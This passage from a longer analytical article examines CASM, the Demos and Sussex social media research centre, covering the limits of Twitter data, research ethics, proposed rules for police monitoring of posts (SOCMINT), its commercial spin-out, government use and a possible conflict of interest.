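Another remedy was to give more weight to groups that Twitter underrepresents, as pollsters do. This is much harder on Twitter, because pollsters can ask people their age, while Twitter users often don't state it. Sloan (2017), in *Who Tweets in the United Kingdom?*, points out that researchers have to infer such details with algorithms of limited reliability and cannot check the results. Weighting also assumes that older people on Twitter think like older people in general, which may not be true, since Blank found that Twitter users also differed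 from other people in their attitudes.

The Oxford Internet Institute, summarising Blank's research in 2017, said these biases made Twitter data unsuitable for forecasting elections or learning the attitudes of large populations. Collecting more tweets would not help. Halford et al. described a wider fear among academics that such data would lead to unsupportable claims and damage the reputation of social research. They looked for a middle way through better methods. *Use of social media for research and analysis*, a study for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, recommended checking all social media data against other sources.

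CASM accepted much of this. Krasodomski-Jones said in *How CASM is exploring new tools for Twitter analysis* that Twitter "isn't a polling tool as such" and that he was not surprised when its results differed from YouGov's. Miller said Twitter would never be as representative as a conventional poll but was faster and might help explain poll results. Surveys had problems too. Tarek Al Baghal of the University of Essex notes that fewer people were responding to them.

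A 2014 debate about Europe between Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, and Nigel Farage, the leader of UKIP, shows how the two methods can work together. Ipsos' *Debating the debate* (2014), which refers readers to the CASM project, analysed 27,024 positive or negative tweets, split almost equally between the two men. It then cited a Guardian/ICM poll, in which 16 per cent of viewers said the debate would change their vote and 69 per cent had already made up their minds. The tweets recorded some viewers' reactions as they watched, but only the poll measured whether viewers thought the debate would affect their vote.

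CASM's conclusions sometimes went further than this defence allows. After the Duggan verdict, Miller warned that his method was not like a poll, but then wrote that British society seemed as divided over policing as it had been during the riots. The tweets, though unrepresentative, are enough to show that two groups held strongly opposed views, but not how large the groups were or whether the division had changed since 2011. The hopes in *Vox Digitas* for closing the democratic deficit face a similar difficulty, because a politician who listened mainly to Twitter would hear more from people who were already better off.

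### Consent and privacy

The 2013 project also promised an ethical framework based on public attitudes and possible harm to the people whose posts researchers studied. Asking tens of thousands of Twitter users for permission was impractical, and many did not know that such research existed. *#SocialEthics* (Evans, Ginnis and Bartlett, 2015) set out guidance after a year of work by Ipsos MORI and Demos. Ipsos reported that, in a survey for the project, 38 per cent of the public knew researchers might analyse their posts, while 57 per cent knew companies used such information to target advertising.

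The public was not enthusiastic either. According to the University of Twente's *Social media research outline of guidance*, 60 per cent of people in the survey thought social media companies should not share data for research, and 74 per cent wanted to be anonymous if they did. A framework based strictly on public attitudes would have ruled out much of CASM's work, and the researchers called instead for higher standards. *Where Next for #Socialethics?* (2017), a later chapter on the same project, complained that technical possibility and commercial interest had so far decided what counted as good practice.

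Anonymity is difficult to guarantee when researchers quote tweets. Miller's article on Duggan left out people's names but printed several of their tweets in quotation marks. Unless he had changed the wording, a reader could have searched for the text and found the writer. Some of the tweets insulted a dead man, and others accused the police of racism.

Finding vulnerable people raises a different concern. Research Live's *Call for better ethical standards in social media research* (2015) notes that the charity Samaritans had withdrawn Radar, an app that looked for signs of distress in people's tweets and alerted their followers. CASM's Father's Day classifier could also pick out distressed people. Somebody could use a list of those people to target them, though using it to spare them an advertisement seems harmless.

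CASM studied public tweets without changing what people saw. Dhiraj Murthy, a sociologist at Goldsmiths, condemned a Facebook experiment that changed the emotional content of posts shown to 689,003 users without proper consent. Reading public tweets carries less risk, mostly that of exposing the people who wrote them.

### Collecting posts from X

CASM developed its methods when researchers could collect large numbers of tweets at little cost. Twitter ended free access to its data for research in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. This is a particular problem for a method that begins with a broad search and discards most of the results. In the Father's Day study, only one tweet in 25 was a request for gift ideas, so a researcher charged per post would pay for 25 tweets to get one request.

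Narrower searches would cost less, but the team might never have noticed the distressed tweets if it had used one. Limits on collection also make Twitcidents harder to study, because researchers have to gather many posts within hours or days and can't predict when. It would cost other researchers more to collect the same posts again and check the results.

Some kinds of research remain possible. In *Extending a Parliamentary Corpus with MPs' Tweets*, Bagci, Abusaleh and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual collection of politicians' posts on X and linked it to records of parliamentary debates. A study like this follows a known list of people, so it needs far fewer posts, and researchers know who wrote them. It can compare what politicians post with what they say in parliament. But CASM wanted to know what the public thought, so it needed posts from people it could not list in advance.

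## Who paid for the work and who used it

Even when tweets were free, somebody had to pay the people who collected, labelled and interpreted them. Demos brought researchers, publicity and contacts in government, while Sussex could supply the software and win academic grants. Other organisations joined particular projects as partners or paying customers.

### Grants and partners

The two sides divided the work on the 2013 research project. Wibberley presented the software to computational linguists, while Miller took the ideas to government, giving a plenary talk that September at the annual conference of the civil service's economists and social researchers, according to NCRM. Miller also gave a paper on social media and intelligence analysis at an academic conference in San Francisco.

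The Economic and Social Research Council, a public body, funded the National Centre for Research Methods, so public money paid for the project, though the amount is unclear. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, may also have supported some of the centre's early work, but no grant record with a date or a sum has been found.

Consultancy brought in more money. The University of Sussex reported in its submission to the 2021 assessment of university research that Weir had carried out more than ten consultancy projects with Miller and Bartlett, and two with Steven Ginnis of Ipsos MORI. Sussex staff can take 85 per cent of the fee for such work as salary or spend it on their research.

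Ipsos MORI was a partner in several studies, including *The Road to Representivity*. For the 2014 debate between Clegg and Farage, the partners sorted more than 68,000 tweets as the two men spoke. Ipsos reported that 72 per cent of the tweets were about style and personality, including jokes, clothes and Farage's sweat, and only 22 per cent were about the arguments. Farage received 75 per cent of the positive tweets, which seemed to match his victory in the snap polls. But negative tweets outnumbered positive ones by eight to one, so his lead came from about 2,250 positive tweets to Clegg's 750. There were too few tweets about the EU to track support for it during the debate.

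BCS, the professional body for information technology, partnered on a report about whether software could help members of Parliament make sense of Twitter. In *Signal and Noise*, Krasodomski-Jones (2017) found that 86 per cent of MPs had accounts and concluded that they could not manage the resulting data without technology. He asked MPs and activists to build a better political culture online, social media companies to adapt their platforms to politics, and technologists to help MPs develop their own tools.

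Both partners had an interest in that conclusion, since BCS promotes the profession and CASM built tools of this kind. But the report did not oversell the data. Krasodomski-Jones warned that a few very active people could dominate a debate and that marketing agencies could make a paid campaign look spontaneous. In a foreword, David Evans of BCS went further and called for a new platform built for politics. BCS may have paid for some or all of the report, but the credits list it only as a partner.

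### Rules for reading people's posts

The founders' background in security also led them to advise the state on when it should be allowed to read what people post. In *#Intelligence*, Omand, Bartlett and Miller (2012) argued that social media intelligence, or SOCMINT, should become a permanent part of intelligence work, but only on a legal basis that the government had defended in public. Demos published the report in April 2012, a few months before it launched the centre.

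The three authors distinguished open collection from intrusive collection. In open collection, an agency might follow public tweets during a riot to learn what was happening, without trying to identify anyone. They thought the state could do this on much the same terms as a university or a company. Intrusive collection meant identifying people or accessing private information, and it could include gathering public posts about a particular person.

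They also proposed six principles, which Demos (2012) listed in its announcement. An agency needed a sufficient and lasting cause, honest motives, proportionate methods, proper authority with outside oversight, and a reasonable chance of success. It should turn to secret intelligence only when open sources were not enough. They wanted the government to review the law, consult the public and set up a SOCMINT centre of excellence, with funding to involve industry and universities.

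A second report, *Policing in an information age*, applied these ideas to the police in March 2013. Bartlett and Miller wrote it with Jeremy Crump and Lynne Middleton. It warned that careless use of SOCMINT could badly damage public trust, and recommended a senior head of social media in every force, accounts staffed around the clock and a national hub to train analysts and share intelligence.

The team found that most Twitter followers of police accounts lived in the force's area, which supports using Twitter to inform local people. It also cited weaker evidence, a figure that 78 per cent of former burglars strongly believed thieves used social media to choose targets. This figure measures only what former burglars believed, and the true number of such burglaries could be much lower.

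The main proposal set out four levels of authorisation, applying the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), then the main British law on surveillance, to social media. The table follows the summary in Demos' *Hire social media chiefs to put ‘Twitter snooping’ on a legal footing*.

| Level | Examples | Who would authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open source | Reading public tweets; anonymous analysis of trends or networks | Nobody under RIPA |
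| 2. Covert directed surveillance | Building a profile of someone from their public posts; linking named people to a group | A police superintendent |
| 3. Covert human intelligence | Joining a closed group with a false account; lying about one's identity in any online contact | A police superintendent |
| 4. Interception or intrusive surveillance | Reading private messages or "friends only" posts; using software to get around restrictions | The Secretary of State for interception; a chief constable for intrusive surveillance |

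Suppose a police force is preparing for a protest march. Counting public tweets that mention the march would be level 1. Reading back through one organiser's public tweets to build a picture of her views would be level 2, even though the tweets are open to anyone. Joining the organisers' closed Facebook group under a false name would be level 3, and reading their private messages would be level 4.

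The level therefore depended on both who could see a post and what the police did with it. This improved on a simple division between public and private, but the boundary between the first two levels could be hard to apply. An analyst who notices an unusual trend will often want to know who started it, and the search becomes level 2 as soon as they start to investigate that person.

### Objections from campaigners and lawyers

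*#Intelligence* came out just before a political dispute over surveillance. In May 2012 the government announced a draft Communications Data Bill, which would give police and intelligence agencies immediate access to records of who had contacted whom online, but not to what they had written. The campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch and the Conservative MP David Davis condemned it as illiberal and indiscriminate. Opponents' main objection was that no judge or minister would have to approve access beforehand.

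The critics objected to the bill, not the Demos report, but Miller answered them in a 2012 article for Prospect. He pointed out that many public bodies could already collect such records with only the approval of a senior member of their own staff, and he doubted that the bill would make things dramatically worse. This was a weak defence, because critics could reasonably reply that the existing powers were also too broad.

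Miller's main argument, that RIPA's approach to privacy did not suit social media, was better. RIPA gave more protection to a conversation at home than to the same conversation in the street, but many social media posts are neither fully public nor fully private. He argued that most people accepted that the state must sometimes intrude, provided it did so accountably and only when necessary. He wanted clear rules for intrusive collection, but thought governments should be able to use information that people had willingly made public, as companies and universities did.

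Two lawyers challenged that last point. Edwards and Urquhart, in *Privacy in Public Spaces*, written in 2015, rejected the common assumption that the police may freely monitor anything that is not behind a password or a privacy setting. They gave two main reasons why people might reasonably expect some privacy even in public posts:

- Many users do not think of the place where they are posting as public.
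- Search engines and automated analysis can assemble scattered remarks into something like a file on a person, which once took the police a great deal of time and effort.

They concluded that British law did not adequately protect people whose public posts the police collected. They also noted that the state can use information to question or imprison someone. This weakens Miller's comparison with companies and universities, because an advertiser's wrong guess usually does little harm to the person it targets.

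The four levels partly meet this objection. When the second report appeared, Bartlett said that posting something on social media "does not make it a free for all", and under level 2 the police would have needed approval to build a file from public posts. The remaining disagreement is about level 1, under which the police could have collected posts in bulk without authorisation if they kept the analysis anonymous. Bartlett and his co-authors assumed that people have no expectation of privacy in a public tweet. Edwards and Urquhart thought they sometimes do, and Miller's own criticism of RIPA gives their view some support. If a street is a poor model for social media, strangers being able to see a post may not settle whether the police should collect it.

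The lawyers also cited *The Road to Representivity* as a critique of using large collections of tweets to profile people. CASM's work on the limits of its data was therefore useful to people who wanted tighter controls on the police.

### CASM Technology

By the time the lawyers wrote, the centre had a commercial branch, CASM Technology. Miller dates the firm to 2014, but Endole's *Casm Technology LLP*, which compiles public company records, gives its founding date as 18 September 2013. Both dates could be right if the founders registered the firm in 2013 and began trading the following year.

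CASM Technology is a limited liability partnership, so its members own it. Weir and Reffin, who set it up, appear in the company records, as does Wibberley. The University of Sussex treats the firm as a spin-out, a company that grew out of its research. Demos isn't among the members Endole lists, but the list is incomplete, and Demos could have had another agreement with the firm.

Outsiders could easily confuse the company with the centre. In a passage about spin-out companies, the university's submission reports an annual turnover of more than £600,000 for "CASM", but it links that name to Demos's web page for the centre. The website listed in the company's own entry belongs to the Sussex laboratory. The submission also reports more than 20 contracts with industry and charities but does not name the customers.

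Itad, a consultancy that evaluates development programmes, has worked with CASM Technology since 2020. Itad's *Harnessing the potential of natural language processing for MEL* (monitoring, evaluation and learning), by two of its consultants and an analyst from the company, describes a study of an organisation that was trying to attract investors to developing markets in Asia and Africa. The study aimed to find out how investors' attitudes had changed.

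The team began with 1.8 million online articles from 41 publications, covering 25 years. Itad's evaluators labelled a small sample, and Method52 used their labels to find about 165,000 articles relevant to investment, 9 per cent of the total. It then classified each as positive or negative. The centre had used the same two steps on tweets. News articles are easier to collect over a long period, and their authors are usually professionals.

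The team checked the results by testing whether changes in sentiment came before changes in investment, share prices, bond yields and exchange rates. The strongest result was that sentiment predicted net investment flows in all three countries studied. That is encouraging, but testing several economic measures makes it more likely that at least one will match by chance, and the article gives neither the size of the effect nor the classifier's error rates. Itad and CASM Technology thought an analyst based in a single country might do nearly as well as the method, and that its advantage was in comparing many countries quickly. They also advised evaluators not to rely on the software alone to show that a programme had caused a change.

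A later project examined social media posts about a global advocacy campaign to find the main themes different campaigners used and how far their messages spread.

### Government users

The fullest evidence of government use comes from documents that Sussex wrote for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research. Public funding bodies use REF results to distribute money, and part of the score depends on the research's effects outside universities. Universities therefore choose their most impressive cases and have good reason to describe them generously.

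Judging by its title in the University of Sussex's *Research impact stories*, Weir's case study for the 2021 assessment was about helping government and business make better decisions on social media content and public safety. In its wider submission, the university claims the work had "far-reaching and significant impacts" on public bodies, industry and society. Neither document names a user or gives an example, so they are poor evidence of what changed.

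A second, much more specific case study, the University of Sussex's *Disrupting the online activity of extremist and terrorist organisations*, describes two studies that the Home Office commissioned from Suraj Lakhani, a Sussex criminologist. Weir and Reffin supplied Method52, and Maura Conway of Dublin City University contributed knowledge of online terrorism. The case study does not name Demos as a partner.

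The first study, from October 2016 to April 2017, collected 119,730 tweets from 722 accounts that supported Islamic State (IS) and 451 that supported other jihadist groups. Twitter had suspended more than a quarter of the IS accounts within five days of their creation, compared with under 1 per cent of the others. A larger study followed between September 2017 and February 2018:

| Group the accounts supported | Accounts | Suspended during the study |
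|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | 1,236 | 94% |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | 1,179 | 23% |
| Taliban | 1,201 | 10% |
| Ahrar al-Sham | 3,782 | 7% |

These gaps are too large for a moderate number of sorting errors to explain. The researchers may have underestimated the difference, because they could not count accounts that Twitter had removed before the team found them. IS supporters were also posting links to smaller sites, so the team suggested that governments should pay more attention to those sites.

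There is good evidence that the Home Office used the work. In October 2019 a senior official there confirmed that it had improved the department's understanding and contributed to briefings for ministers. A United Nations counter-terrorism committee cited the first study in 2018 when it called for more help for small platforms.

Another of the university's claims is less convincing. In November 2017 Amber Rudd, then home secretary, told Parliament that Twitter was using artificial intelligence to remove 95 per cent of illegal material. The university suggests that her figure echoed the team's finding that Twitter probably removed more than 90 per cent of IS accounts. But the team had measured how many accounts disappeared, not how Twitter found them or how much illegal material it missed. Rudd could have got her number from Twitter. The published case study omits several passages, including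 the evidence for an effect on Home Office budgets.

The only government purchase with a known price came in 2018. Contracts Finder (2018), the government's database of public contracts, records a payment of £58,960 for nine months of social media analysis for the inspectorate of police and fire services in England and Wales. The inspectorate wanted to use public posts as part of its evidence when assessing forces. It awarded the contract without competition, as the rules allowed for a purchase of that size.

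The supplier was CASM Consulting LLP, based in East Sussex. The name, the location and the use of natural language processing suggest a connection with Weir and Reffin's company, CASM Technology, but that company does not appear in the contract record, so the two may have been legally separate.

### A possible conflict of interest

People connected with CASM advised the state to make more use of social media, and later sold it analysis or carried out research for it. *#Intelligence* also recommended public funding to involve industry and universities in SOCMINT. Method52 was designed for anonymous analysis of large trends, which fell under the only level of the 2013 scheme that required no authorisation.

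The dates make a deliberate plan less likely. *#Intelligence* appeared 17 months before the company existed, and the policing report about six months before. None of the Sussex developers co-wrote either report. The proposals would also have restricted the police by requiring officers to get approval before building profiles from public posts. People who build such tools understand what the tools can reveal, which is a good reason to consult them about the rules.

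Miller is the clearest link between the two activities, because he co-wrote both reports and co-founded the company. By March 2013 the centre was also days away from starting its software project with Sussex. There is no evidence that he or anyone else changed a recommendation to create business, but readers of the policing report would have had reason to want to know about the software.

The publicity for the reports disclosed little of this. In 2013 Demos identified Bartlett as the centre's director but did not mention Sussex, the software or who had paid for the research. A year earlier it had introduced Omand as a visiting professor at King's College London without mentioning his former post at GCHQ, although Miller mentioned it in his article soon afterwards. The full reports may contain more detailed acknowledgements. There was no company to declare at the time, but Demos could have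 added a sentence saying that the centre was developing tools for analysing social media.

The overlap with security work seems to have continued. Weir and Reffin are both members of another partnership, Socmintech LLP, whose name appears to combine "SOCMINT" and "tech". The name is not evidence of what the partnership sells or to whom.

### The company and the centre in 2025 and 2026

CASM Technology was still active at the end of 2025. Endole lists three people who became members that April, including Jonathan Jones, probably the analyst who wrote about the work with Itad. The firm filed its accounts for the year to March 2025 on 29 December, and its next accounts are due by the end of December 2026.

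The firm remains small, with seven employees in March 2024, one fewer than the year before. Its net assets rose 89 per cent over that year to about £742,000, but its cash fell by £64,000 to £320,000, so the growth came from other assets, perhaps money owed by customers. The figures do not include turnover, profit or the share of work that still involves social media.

The position of the original centre is harder to establish because it was a research unit within Demos and would not normally file its own accounts. It is uncertain whether Demos still used the CASM name in 2026 or still worked regularly with the Sussex laboratory.
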